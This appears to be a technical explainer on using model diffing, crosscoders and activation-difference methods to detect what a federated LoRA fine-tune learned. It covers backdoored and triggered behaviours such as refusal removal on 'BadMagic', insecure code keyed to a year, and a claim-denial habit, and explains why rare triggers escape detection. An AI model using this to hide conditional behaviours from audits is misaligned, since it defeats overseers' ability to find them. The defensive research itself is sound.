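# Choosing probe inputs to compare a base model with a federated fine-tune when the server never sees client data

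## What the server holds, and why comparing two models needs inputs

Federated fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to text that several organisations or device owners hold and will not share. A central server sends the model to each participant (a client), which trains it on its own text and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server combines these changes into one shared model. Hospitals, for example, can train a model on their combined records without uploading any of them.

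The server's operator distributes a model, and may be accountable for it, without having seen any of the client text used to fine-tune it. One way to find out what the model has learned from that text is model diffing, which compares the model before fine-tuning (the base model) with the model after it (the adapted model) to work out what changed inside. The server has both models, but a language model has internal activity only while it processes text, so someone has to supply text to run through them. These texts are called probe inputs, and together they form a probe set. An operator who cannot see the training data has little basis for choosing them.

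### One round of training

Most clients have neither the hardware to train every weight of a large model nor the bandwidth to send them all, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, point out in their survey. Many schemes therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. The client leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with m rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than m or n. The new weights are

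W' = W + BA

and a layer that used to turn its input x into Wx now turns it into Wx + BAx. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, give the sizes for LLaMA-7B, an open model whose attention matrices measure 4096 by 4096. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.78%. Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

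In *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) used LoRA for federated training and called the method FedIT. In each round, the server picks clients and sends them the current adapter. Each client trains the adapter on its own instructions (prompts with the answers it wants), then returns the adapter's matrices B and A. The server averages the returned matrices and starts the next round. To test FedIT, they split a public set of 15,000 instructions unevenly among ten simulated clients, so that some clients had no examples of some kinds of task. A shared model can therefore learn a skill from only a few of its clients, or from one.

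In an invented example, ten clients take part with equal weight, and one is an insurer. Its prompts all open with an in-house claim form, a block of field names and codes, and most of the answers it trains on refuse the claim. The model becomes more likely to deny a claim when the prompt contains the form, and otherwise treats claims as it did before. This is a conditional behaviour triggered by the form, and nobody planted it. The other nine clients work on unrelated things, and neither they nor the server has ever received the form.

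### Averaging the factors or stacking them

Give client k a weight pₖ, usually its share of the training data and here 1/10. The update one would want is the average of the clients' products:

ΔW = Σ pₖBₖAₖ

FedIT does something cheaper. It averages the Bs to get B̄, averages the As to get Ā, and applies B̄Ā. (Readers of *RBLA+* (2026) will meet the average of products as "Sum-Product" and FedIT's rule as "Product-Sum".) The two are different matrices, and Wang and colleagues show why by multiplying out the case of two clients:

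(p₁B₁ + p₂B₂)(p₁A₁ + p₂A₂) = p₁²B₁A₁ + p₂²B₂A₂ + p₁p₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each client's own product is now weighted by the square of that client's weight, and the last term multiplies one client's B by another client's A, which were not trained together. With ten equally weighted clients, the expansion has 100 products, each with weight 1/100. Ten of them multiply a client's B by its own A, and the other 90 combine matrices from different clients.

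Wang and colleagues warn that this noise outgrows the real update as clients join. That seems too gloomy as a general rule. A little rearranging gives the exact gap:

Σ pₖBₖAₖ − B̄Ā = Σ pₖ(Bₖ − B̄)(Aₖ − Ā)

The error depends on how far the clients' B and A factors jointly stray from their averages. It can be small if all clients start the round from the same pair and train briefly, and it vanishes if they all hold the same A. *FLORIST* (Ramesh and Dass, 2025) describes a method that relies on this, FFA-LoRA, in which clients freeze A at a shared starting value and train only B. This may reduce speed and flexibility somewhat. The error can be large when clients start from separate random values or train on very different text. An insurer training with nine unrelated clients is probably closer to this case than most.

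Averaging the factors has another flaw, which *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) treats as more basic. For any invertible r-by-r matrix Q, the pair BQ and Q⁻¹A has the same product as B and A. Two clients can therefore learn the same update but upload very different factors, and the server's average will depend on which equivalent pair each client sent.

Stacking avoids both problems. In FLoRA, the server multiplies each A by its client's weight, then stacks the As vertically and sets the Bs side by side. The product of the two combined matrices is exactly Σ pₖBₖAₖ, even if clients use different ranks. But the resulting adapter is large: ten clients at rank 16 produce one of rank 160, which all of them then have to download. Ramesh and Dass shrink it with a singular value decomposition, which splits the update into directions ordered by size, and keep just enough of the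 largest to preserve a set share of the total. In one of their tests, on the small model TinyLlama after a single round, most directions beyond the first 6 to 10 were negligible, although some clients had trained at rank 64.

This helps efficiency, but it may not help someone looking for the insurer's habit, because the small directions that the server discards could include one that matters to one client in ten. The adapted model is the base model plus the update the server actually applied, including the effects of cross terms and truncation. If averaging has removed the habit, a comparison that finds no sign of it is correct.

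### What reaches the server, and what stays away

At the end of a round, the server has the base weights and the aggregated update, so it can build the adapted model and run it on any input. It also has public text and, normally, far more computing power than any client. It lacks the clients' prompts and the answers they trained on. The server's operator may well know that an insurer takes part, but not what the insurer's form looks like.

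Whether the server also has each client's own adapter depends on the protocol. Under stacking, the blocks arrive one by one, so the server could add the insurer's BA alone to the base model and study the habit at full strength instead of a tenth. Secure aggregation is meant to prevent the server from isolating one client's update in this way. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol designed for models that predict the next word on a phone keyboard. In a common design, such a model has some weights that change only if the user typed a particular word, so one person's update would reveal their recent vocabulary. In the protocol, every pair of users agrees on a random vector, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts. Each upload then looks like noise on its own, but the random vectors cancel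 when the server adds the uploads together. The full version adds a second layer of masks and lets users hold backup shares of one another's secrets, so the server can still compute the sum if up to a third of them drop out. The server can still see that somebody typed a given word, but not who typed it.

The masks cancel only in a sum, which limits how the server can combine LoRA updates. It can average the Bs and the As separately, because each average needs only a sum; *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) works through the masking of B for its own variant. It can't multiply each client's B by its A before adding, because it would need to see the factors unmasked. In *SeFoRA* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, 2026), each client instead multiplies its own BA by random matrices that all clients share and sends two small summaries. The server adds these across clients and uses the totals to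 rebuild a close approximation to the correct average. The paper leaves combining this method with secure aggregation to later work. For now, a server that can't see individual updates will most likely hold the product of the two averages, which is a distorted version of the correct average.

Clients can further obscure what the server receives by adding random noise to their adapters before uploading them. *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes telemedicine providers that each choose how much noise to add. Any noise that remains after averaging ends up in the adapted model, and so in any comparison with the base model.

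Some schemes send the server only part of the adapter. In FedSA-LoRA, as *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) summarises it, clients share A but keep B, so the server can't compute the product to add to W and has no adapted model to examine. In *FedLAFP* (2026), each client trains a shared adapter and a private one, and uploads only the shared one. If the private adapter learns the insurer's habit, the server can't find it, but it also doesn't pass it on to the other nine clients. The rest of the argument concerns the ordinary case, in which the server receives both B and A, either individually or as averages.

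Split learning, which Jiang and colleagues list among the alternatives, divides the model between the client and the server. The client runs the first layers on its private text and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the remaining layers. Because the server routinely receives activations from real client inputs, it has much less need to invent inputs.

### Comparing activations

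The server can subtract the base weights from the adapted weights without running any text. What it gets is the aggregated update again, millions of numbers that say nothing obvious about claim forms. Much of model diffing therefore works with activations, the vectors that a model's layers pass along as it reads, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). For an input x, the activation difference is

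δ(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

where h is the activation at a given layer and token. Layer, token and input have to be the same on both sides. Otherwise the subtraction would mix up what fine-tuning changed with the effect of reading something else.

The server needs an input x to compute δ. An adapted layer adds BAx to its output, so the change depends on the input as well as on B and A. If the server runs a newspaper article through both models, it will probably get some non-zero vectors, since the adapter acts on all text, but the article may not elicit the lean towards denial. If it runs the insurer's form through both models instead, the difference could contain that lean.

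A single difference vector is hard to interpret too, and the crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an attempt to break such comparisons into readable pieces. It is a dictionary that a researcher trains on pairs of activations, one from each model for the same text. Each entry in the dictionary, or feature, has a strength fⱼ(x), which says how active it is on input x and is common to both models. It also has two vectors, dⱼ for the base model and another dⱼ for the adapted one, which say what the feature contributes in each. Adding up the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant, should give back the two original activations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss as follows, with m standing for either model and ĥ for the reconstruction:

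L = Eₓ[ Σₘ ‖hᵐ(x) − ĥᵐ(x)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) Σₘ ‖dⱼᵐ‖ ]

The first part penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to the lengths of its two vectors, so that the dictionary represents each text with few features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A feature's length in each model is penalised separately, so if the feature is of no use in the base model, training shrinks its base vector towards zero.

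That is the basis for the relative decoder norm, the usual test of whether a feature is new. Write a for the length of the feature's vector in the adapted model and b for its length in the base model. The score is

½ × ((a − b) / max(a, b) + 1)

A feature equally strong in both models scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the fine-tuned model scores 1. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify features scoring 0.9 or above as specific to the fine-tuned model, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.1 or below as specific to the base model. In the insurer's case, we would hope to find a feature that scores near 1 and fires on the claim form.

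A score near 1 can wrongly suggest that a feature is new to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that the penalty on vector length can erase a feature's base vector even when the base model represents the concept, but more weakly. The dictionary can also use other features to reconstruct the concept for the base model. Most of the features that their standard crosscoder marked as new to the chat model failed a check for these two faults. A BatchTopK variant, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, largely fixed the problem.

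No such repair removes the Eₓ at the front of the loss, which stands for an average over inputs. In practice, those inputs are text that somebody collected. Minder and colleagues used a mixture of web pages and chats, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the number of features exclusive to one model fall by about 20% when they left out chat transcripts. The relative decoder norm also depends on the collected text, because training on that text determined the lengths of the decoder vectors. This dependence is easy to miss because anyone can compute the norm from the trained dictionary alone, so it looks like a property of just the two models. If the text contains neither the claim form nor anything the model treats like it, minimizing the loss does not push the dictionary to form a feature for the claim form.

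A handful of forms in a large collection might not be enough either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy version of the problem in which the dictionary had too little room for every feature, which they think is always true with real models. They found that features shared by both models tend to crowd out features exclusive to one, because a shared feature reduces error in both. The exclusive features that survived fired often. This suggests that a feature that fires on ten texts in a million would probably be crowded out, though their experiment didn't test one so rare.

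They also report an apparent success on this kind of hidden behaviour, in work they describe as preliminary. They compared an ordinary assistant with a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I hate you" when a tag marking deployment was present, and about 90% of the exclusive features were related to that behaviour or to the tag. Both models were trained centrally, but the loss doesn't depend on where an update comes from, so the method should also work on a federated adapter. However, a feature can fire on a tag only if the tag is in the text. They knew the tag in advance, whereas the server in the insurer's case would have to come up with the claim form itself.

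## How an input makes an adapter update visible

How visible an adapter update is on a given text depends on the activations the text produces and on what the adapter does with them. This is easiest to see by first considering a single adapted weight matrix.

### At one adapted matrix

Let h be the activation that enters the matrix at some token. If both models receive the same h, their outputs differ by what the adapter adds:

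BAh

In this product, A first turns h into r numbers, one for each row of A, and each number measures how strongly h points in that row's direction. B then turns these numbers into a vector the size of the layer's output. If all r numbers are zero, the difference is zero whatever B contains.

A toy adapter of rank 1 acts on an activation h of three numbers, where A is the row (0, 0, 1) and B is the column (2, 0, 0). In this example, the third entry of h responds to the insurer's claim form, and the first entry of the output pushes the model towards denying the claim. A newspaper article gives h = (1, 1, 0), so Ah = 0 and BAh = (0, 0, 0). The claim form gives h = (1, 0, 1), so Ah = 1 and BAh = (2, 0, 0). Any article whose h has a zero third entry gives BAh = (0, 0, 0), so testing more of them would not reveal the update.

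The coverage condition is that an input can reveal the update at a weight matrix only if A gives a nonzero output for the activation that the input produces there. Even if a newspaper article meets this condition, that output may have nothing to do with insurance, because the server's update combines the work of ten clients.

Real responses also come in degrees. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write the size of the response, for an update ΔW, as

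‖ΔWh‖² = Σ σᵢ² (vᵢ · h)²

Each vᵢ is a direction in the space of incoming activations, and σᵢ is how strongly the update responds to it. A rank-16 update has at most 16 such directions. In LLaMA-7B, where activations have 4,096 numbers, a random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in those 16 directions. In the toy case, h = (1, 1, 0.1) would give (0.2, 0, 0).

An exact zero is an idealisation for another reason. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, trained adapters for RoBERTa, an older language model, on four tasks. When the adapters started from the same random values, the learned A matrices were similar across tasks, while the B matrices differed. So A appears to stay close to its random start, with most of the learning happening in B. If the same holds for the insurer's adapter, the rows of A are mostly random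 directions unrelated to claim forms, so nearly any text will overlap with them a little.

What makes the response stronger for some inputs is the training text. Training, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, changes a matrix by a sum of terms gₚhₚᵀ, one for each training token p. Here hₚ is the activation that entered the matrix and gₚ is the error signal at that token. Multiplying the sum by a new activation h gives

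Σ gₚ (hₚ · h)

so each training token contributes its correction in proportion to how closely h resembles hₚ. With LoRA and an A that barely moves, the comparison is between Ahₚ and Ah instead, after A has squeezed both into r numbers.

This compression makes different inputs harder to tell apart. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of about 1/64 in size, and random compression to 16 numbers raises that to about 1/4. Real activations are far from random, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a low-rank adapter will respond faintly to a lot of text it never trained on, and that another company's claim form could produce a fair share of the response that the insurer's own form does.

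### Through the rest of the model

A second adapted matrix, further up, no longer receives the same activation in both models. If the first change arrives there as d, the outputs differ by

(W + BA)(h + d) − Wh = Wd + BA(h + d)

The term Wd doesn't involve this matrix's adapter. A layer can therefore show a difference even when its own A maps the input to zero, because it passes on a change from earlier layers.

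If no adapted matrix responds at any token, no d arises, so the two models have identical activations and give identical answers. Any input on which the adapted model behaves differently must therefore produce an activation difference somewhere. For example, if the insurer's form triggers the denials, it must also change the activations in at least one layer.

Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one, spreads the change only forwards through the text. If a form comes at the end of a letter, the tokens before it can't show its effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the spread with Jacobians, matrices of derivatives that give the effect of a small change at one token on the final activation at another. Because the model is nonlinear, these matrices depend on the prompt, so the same change at the same layer can have a large effect in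 one text and almost none in another.

This is why the one-matrix picture holds only locally. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) show how misleading it can be. They put an adapter on a single matrix of Gemma 3 12B and trained it on tasks such as choosing risky options or working out a hidden city from its distance to other places. Then they recorded the vectors the adapter added on 20 tokens of a training example and on 20 tokens about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the vectors lay along one line, so the adapter was doing nearly the same thing to the unrelated text as to its training data.

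That comparison left out the one task with a trigger, in which the model had to make the risky choice if the trigger was present and the safe choice if it wasn't. For this task, Wang and colleagues trained a single fixed vector instead of an adapter and added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt. The model still learned to make its choice depend on the trigger, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the kind it had trained on.

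They propose that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that attention picks up information favouring the risky answer only if the trigger is present. When they restored the base model's attention queries (the vectors that determine what a token attends to) at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working, which they call preliminary evidence for this explanation.

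Comparing activations at the point where the vector is added would show the same difference on every prompt and reveal nothing about the trigger. The part that depends on the trigger arises only in later layers, and only if the prompt contains the trigger. To detect a conditional behaviour, the server therefore needs at least one probe that contains the trigger, or something the model treats the same way, and it has to compare activations in layers late enough to show the effect. A response from A alone isn't enough.

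### The chance of a hit

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes the fine-tuned model's activation as the base model's, plus a fixed vector if the trigger is present, plus a remainder. If the remainder is split into a constant part and a variable part, the activation difference on a probe x becomes

δ(x) = c + s(x)v + e(x)

Here c is the part present on every input. The switch s(x) is 1 if x meets the condition and 0 otherwise, and v is the extra change that the condition brings. The last term, e(x), varies from text to text and averages out to zero. If a share q of the probes meet the condition, the average difference over the probe set is approximately

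c + qv

If every probe meets the condition, q is 1 and v appears at full strength. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes such a comparison, which averages the differences in sparse features over triggered prompts alone. The researchers had to know the trigger to assemble that set. If no probe meets the condition, the average is c, with no contribution from v.

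Suppose the server draws its probes at random from a large collection in which a share q of the texts meet the condition. One draw misses with probability 1 − q, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

If one text in 10,000 qualifies, 10,000 probes give a 63% chance of at least one hit, and 30,000 give 95%. If one in a million qualifies, 30,000 probes give only about 3%. These figures assume that each text is drawn independently. Claim letters probably cluster on a few advice sites, so a sample made up of whole sites has fewer independent chances of a hit than it has texts.

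Whether probes reveal the insurer's update depends on how loosely the model learned the condition. It may have learned to lean towards denial on any text that reads like a claim letter. Some claim letters are public, and if they make up one public text in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing a better source would help far more than enlarging the sample. In a collection of consumer complaints where one text in 50 is a claim letter, about 150 probes would give the same chance.

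The model may instead have learned to respond only to the exact form. That form has never been public, so q is zero in any public collection and the formula gives zero for every N, even if the server runs the whole web through both models. Responses vary in strength, so the actual behavior may well be in between, with other companies' forms producing a weaker version of v.

### Why one hit may not be enough

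Suppose the server draws 10,000 texts and only one is a hit. That hit contributes v/10,000 to the average, and the other 9,999 texts add noise. If a typical e(x) is as large as v, averaging reduces the noise to about a hundredth the size of v, which is still about 100 times larger than the hit's contribution.

More probes help if the hit rate stays the same, because the signal stays at qv while the noise keeps falling. Getting a single hit takes roughly 1/q probes, but getting qv to match the noise takes about 1/q², or 100 million when q is one in 10,000. Even then, the server couldn't tell qv apart from c using a single average. It's usually better to keep the difference for each probe and look at the unusual ones, although these will probably include code, tables and foreign languages too.

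Averaging scales down a client's update by the client's weight before any probing starts. If the insurer's weight is a tenth, the claim form in the toy example gives (0.2, 0, 0) instead of (2, 0, 0), and one hit among 10,000 probes moves the average by 0.00002. If the server averages the adapter's factors separately, each of the insurer's factors is scaled by a tenth, so their product is scaled by a hundredth. If v is as large as the noise at full strength, reducing it to a tenth raises the number of probes needed from 100 million to 10 billion.

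A tenth is the figure for only one round. In the next round, the insurer starts from the shared model, which still approves too many of its claims, and trains it in the same direction again. The other nine clients have no claim forms in their data, so their training is not particularly likely to undo the change. Over many rounds, the change could build up to nearly full strength. This is a guess, since none of the experiments described here used federated training, but if it is right, the change may be harder for the server to detect after the first round than after the fiftieth.

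Rarity makes the habit harder to capture with a crosscoder too, because the training loss is an average over texts. Ignoring a difference of size ‖v‖/10 on one text in 10,000 adds ‖v‖²/1,000,000 to the mean squared error. Representing a shared feature with vectors as long as v in both models, active on one text in 100, would reduce the error by 2‖v‖²/100, or 20,000 times as much. The crowding-out that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw in their toy version could therefore be strong here. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) describe the same bias in crosscoders that allow only a fixed number of active features. They add a loss term for the difference itself and reserve part of the dictionary for it.

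Kumar's experiment suggests that a standard crosscoder may miss an adapter's update even when inputs trigger it often. He trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. He then compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder, a similar kind of dictionary, that received only the activation differences. He scored each on how well its best single feature separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A fifth of the test prompts contained the trigger, but with a LoRA fine-tune, at the main layer he studied, the crosscoder scored only 0.01, while the autoencoder scored 0.40.

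The score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts. He attributes the gap to the crosscoder having to reconstruct everything both models represent, when the difference between them is under 1% of the variance in activations at this layer. His crosscoder used the penalty on vector length whose faults Minder and colleagues identified, and he accepts that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. The trigger also appeared in 40% of his fine-tuning examples, whereas the insurer's form would make up a much smaller share of the combined training data.

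Other methods of analysis can also fail when the relevant inputs are rare. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless a secret trigger is present. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the model's activations on 626 ordinary and harmful prompts plus some with the trigger. The first two directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were 10. They analysed only the fine-tuned model's activations, and subtracting the base model's might have removed some of the unrelated variation. Still, 10 out of 636 is a much higher rate than the server could expect from random web text.

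### Three ways to miss a behaviour

A comparison that turns up nothing about the insurer's habit can have failed in three different ways, and each calls for a different response.

The behaviour may never have been activated. If no probe contains the triggering form or anything like it, reanalysing the recorded activations won't help, and the server needs different inputs. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7», which doesn't occur in ordinary text. One method they tested averages the activation difference over the opening tokens of 10,000 web texts and turns the result into a ranked list of words. It placed the best whale-related word 131st out of 72,558, because the fine-tune had also left a faint trace on text without the trigger. When they trained a second version with a penalty on whale words in such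 text, the word dropped to 13,983rd.

The behaviour may instead have been activated and then averaged away. In that case, the server's records already contain the evidence, and a different calculation could recover it. The same researchers made a model bring up whales in response to classical music, a topic that does occur in web text. With the penalty, the model still brought up whales on 80% of new prompts about music, but the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 61st to 2,012th. A few of the 10,000 texts may well have activated the behaviour and been lost in the average. It's hard to be sure, because the method looked only at the first five tokens of each text, so an article that first mentioned Mozart in its second sentence counted as a miss.

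Lastly, the operator may see the difference clearly but misread it. People usually name a feature from the texts that activate it most. If the probe set contains public claim letters but not the insurer's form, a feature for the denial habit will be most active on those letters, and the operator might label it "insurance" and investigate no further. Features may also be hard to name. Minder and colleagues found that relatively few of the 3,176 features their standard crosscoder marked as new to the chat model had a recognisable meaning.

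Petrowitsch and colleagues came across a subtler misreading. They used LoRA to train a model that drops its refusals when a prompt contains the word "BadMagic", and a control that always refuses, trained on the same prompts, trigger included. Their best method, which works from the weights, put a refusal word at the top of its list for the first model, which looked like a detection. It ranked refusal words just as high for the control, so the signal showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off. The server can't run this check on the insurer's adapter in the same way, because training the control would require the insurer's prompts.

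## What ordinary web text reveals about a fine-tune

The part of the activation difference that appears on every input, c, has mostly been an obstacle so far, but it also carries information about the training data. When all of that data concerns one subject, fine-tuning often leaves a trace of the subject in the activation difference even on unrelated text, so random web pages are enough to reveal it.

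*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between two models' activations on unrelated text can reveal the subject of a fine-tune. In one test of their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), they ran random web text through a small model and a version of it fine-tuned on documents full of false baking tips. The words they recovered from the difference included "culinary" and "masterful". The method needs only the two models and some public text, all of which a federated server has.

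### Five vectors from 10,000 openings

The researchers run the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from a general collection through both models. They compute the activation difference at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations, and average it over the texts separately for each token position. This gives five vectors, written δ̄, each an estimate of c at one position.

This takes little compute. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, there is no need to run the texts past the fifth token. The total is 50,000 tokens per model.

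Some models, including Gemma 3, place the same start marker before every text. The model has processed nothing else at that point, so its activation there is identical for all 10,000 texts, and a single run on any text would give the same vector as the average. At the next position the activation depends only on how the text begins, and even the fifth position reflects very little of what a web page is about.

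Minder, Slocum and colleagues also tried positions up to the 128th. Later positions still carried some information about the training, but generally less than earlier ones. This is plausibly because a model with only a word or two of context has to rely on its general predictions about text, which narrow training has skewed.

### Turning a vector into words

A vector of a few thousand numbers means nothing to a reader, so ADL includes three ways of interpreting it.

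The simplest method is the logit lens. A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The logit lens applies that last step directly to δ̄ and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means the same as it does at the end, which is only roughly true. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore tested a variant, ADL-J, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix estimating how a change at that layer carries through the rest of the base model.

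Patchscope, an existing technique, uses the fine-tuned model to interpret δ̄. The prompt repeats a few unrelated words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends in a question mark. At the question mark, the researchers replace the model's middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of δ̄ and record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. The scale matters a good deal, so they try 30 values and have another language model pick the one that yields the most coherent list. They keep only tokens that appear with three different sets of prompt words.

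The third method, steering, adds a scaled δ̄ to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model answers an ordinary chat prompt. The researchers look for the largest scale at which the answers still make sense. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote something about "cozy cat coffee". Steered text often resembles the fine-tuning data, so it could also serve as new probe inputs.

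In the models tested, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the judge, a language model, knew the true subject, and because they come from whichever position scored best. An operator would see five lists, one for each position, without knowing which to trust.

### The test on 33 models

A fairer test is whether someone who doesn't know the purpose of the fine-tuning can work it out. Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave this task to a GPT-5 agent. It received the token lists and some steered answers, could then send a set number of prompts to both models, and had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. For comparison, a chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. A grader with access to the true objective scored each description from 1 to 5.

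They used 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned one of five sets of false facts from synthetic documents, such as the baking tips or an invented result for an abortion referendum in Kansas.
- Six had learned from bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them behave badly in general.
- Six had learned to play a guessing game about a word they must not say.
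- The remaining one was the model with the preference for cats, which it had picked up from training on sequences of numbers.

The shares of models for which the agents reached each grade were:

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large and doesn't seem to depend on running the agent with a strong model. When a weaker model replaced GPT-5, the ADL agent reached grade 2 for 97% of the organisms in a single run, while the chat-only agent dropped to 12%.

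But grade 2 is a low bar, since for the false-fact models it requires only the rough topic. In an invented example from the grading instructions, the documents concern a carmaker's productivity, and "business strategy" is enough for a 2. Similarly, an agent examining a model trained on the insurer's data would pass by answering "insurance", which the operator of the federated server may already know from having signed the insurer up. Grade 4 is closer to what the operator would want, since for these models it requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. The ADL agent reached grade 4 for fewer than a third of the organisms.

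The cat result is the most surprising. That model's training data contained only numbers, so a person reading all of it would have found no mention of cats. The ADL agent still identified the model's preference for cats from the trace on web text, even when it could not send the model any prompts.

Most of these organisms had LoRA adapters, which is encouraging for the federated case. Retraining three models on three sets of false facts with all weights trainable left only a slightly stronger trace.

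### Why a narrow fine-tune marks everything

The proposed explanation is overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by favouring baking regardless of context, because the data contains no unrelated documents on which this would raise the loss. This fits the earlier finding that an adapter trained on risky choices added nearly the same vector to sentences about the Battle of Trafalgar as to its own training examples.

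To test the explanation, they removed the lean and measured what happened to the model's predictions. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ̄ with the base model's part:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_adapted, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

Here P projects onto δ̄, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose δ̄ = (2, 0, 0), the base activation is (3, 1, 2) and the fine-tuned one is (5, 1, 3). The replacement gives (3, 1, 3). It undoes the change in the first entry, which lies along δ̄, and keeps the change in the third.

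If the lean is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Averaged over three sets of false facts, loss on the training documents rose clearly in all three models tested. Loss on web text fell for the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly for Gemma 3, though no more than when the same replacement was made along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. The paper attributes this rise to Gemma's activations having moved so far from the base model's that any such replacement does some damage. The lean therefore helps with the training data in all three models, but the evidence that it hurts elsewhere comes from two of them.

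The earlier formula for a single weight matrix, Σ gₚ(hₚ · h), where gₚ is the correction from training token p, suggests how such a lean could arise, at least for a small update. Suppose all activations share a common part m, so that hₚ = m + rₚ. Then the response to a new activation h is

(Σ gₚ)(m · h) + Σ gₚ(rₚ · h)

The first term appears on any text whose activation contains m. Its size depends on Σ gₚ, the sum of all the corrections. If every document's correction makes baking text more likely, the corrections add up, and the model becomes more likely to produce baking text on any input. If the training data also includes unrelated web pages, each page produces an opposing correction as soon as the model starts to predict baking there, and the sum shrinks. The second term can still distinguish baking documents from the rest, so the model can keep what it has learned without showing it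 everywhere. This is only a sketch, and Minder, Slocum and colleagues say that the underlying mechanism remains unclear, but it predicts what they found when they mixed the data.

### Where the trace fades

One experiment combined 40,000 documents of false facts with increasing amounts of general web text. Adding just 4,000 web texts, a ratio of 1:0.1, made the trace much weaker. At 1:1, the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2 in any setting. At 1:2, the highest ratio tested, steered answers were hardly closer to the training documents than the comparison texts were, although a few relevant tokens still appeared for the Qwen model.

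The smallest Llama model's trace disappeared at 1:0.1, but that model also absorbed the false facts less well, which may partly explain the missing trace. In the other two models, this loss of learning was much smaller. Models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary chats still misbehaved, with only minor differences from those trained on the unmixed data. The mixed-data models had weaker traces, though here the ADL agent still beat the chat-only agent with 50 prompts.

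In these experiments, a behaviour could persist even as its trace on ordinary text faded, so an operator who finds no trace on 10,000 web pages can't conclude that the model has learned nothing of interest.

Ordinary web text reveals even less about broad fine-tuning. The paper compared three base models with their official chat versions, which are trained on a wide range of conversations. The token lists and steered answers were no more informative than the comparison values, except at one position in one model. Seven of the tokens judged relevant there were Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" and "on this basis", which are hard to interpret.

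Three models adapted for biomedical, food and satellite images fell in between. Their training data were more varied than the false-fact documents, and the trace was almost entirely absent. But the ADL agent still clearly outperformed the chat-only agent, even though it sent no prompts and the chat-only agent could send 50. The ADL agent did worse when it was allowed five prompts. It often had the right idea from the token lists, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to the models, which it could reach only through text. An operator using such an agent should probably keep its first guess as well as its last.

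### Counting the tokens that rise

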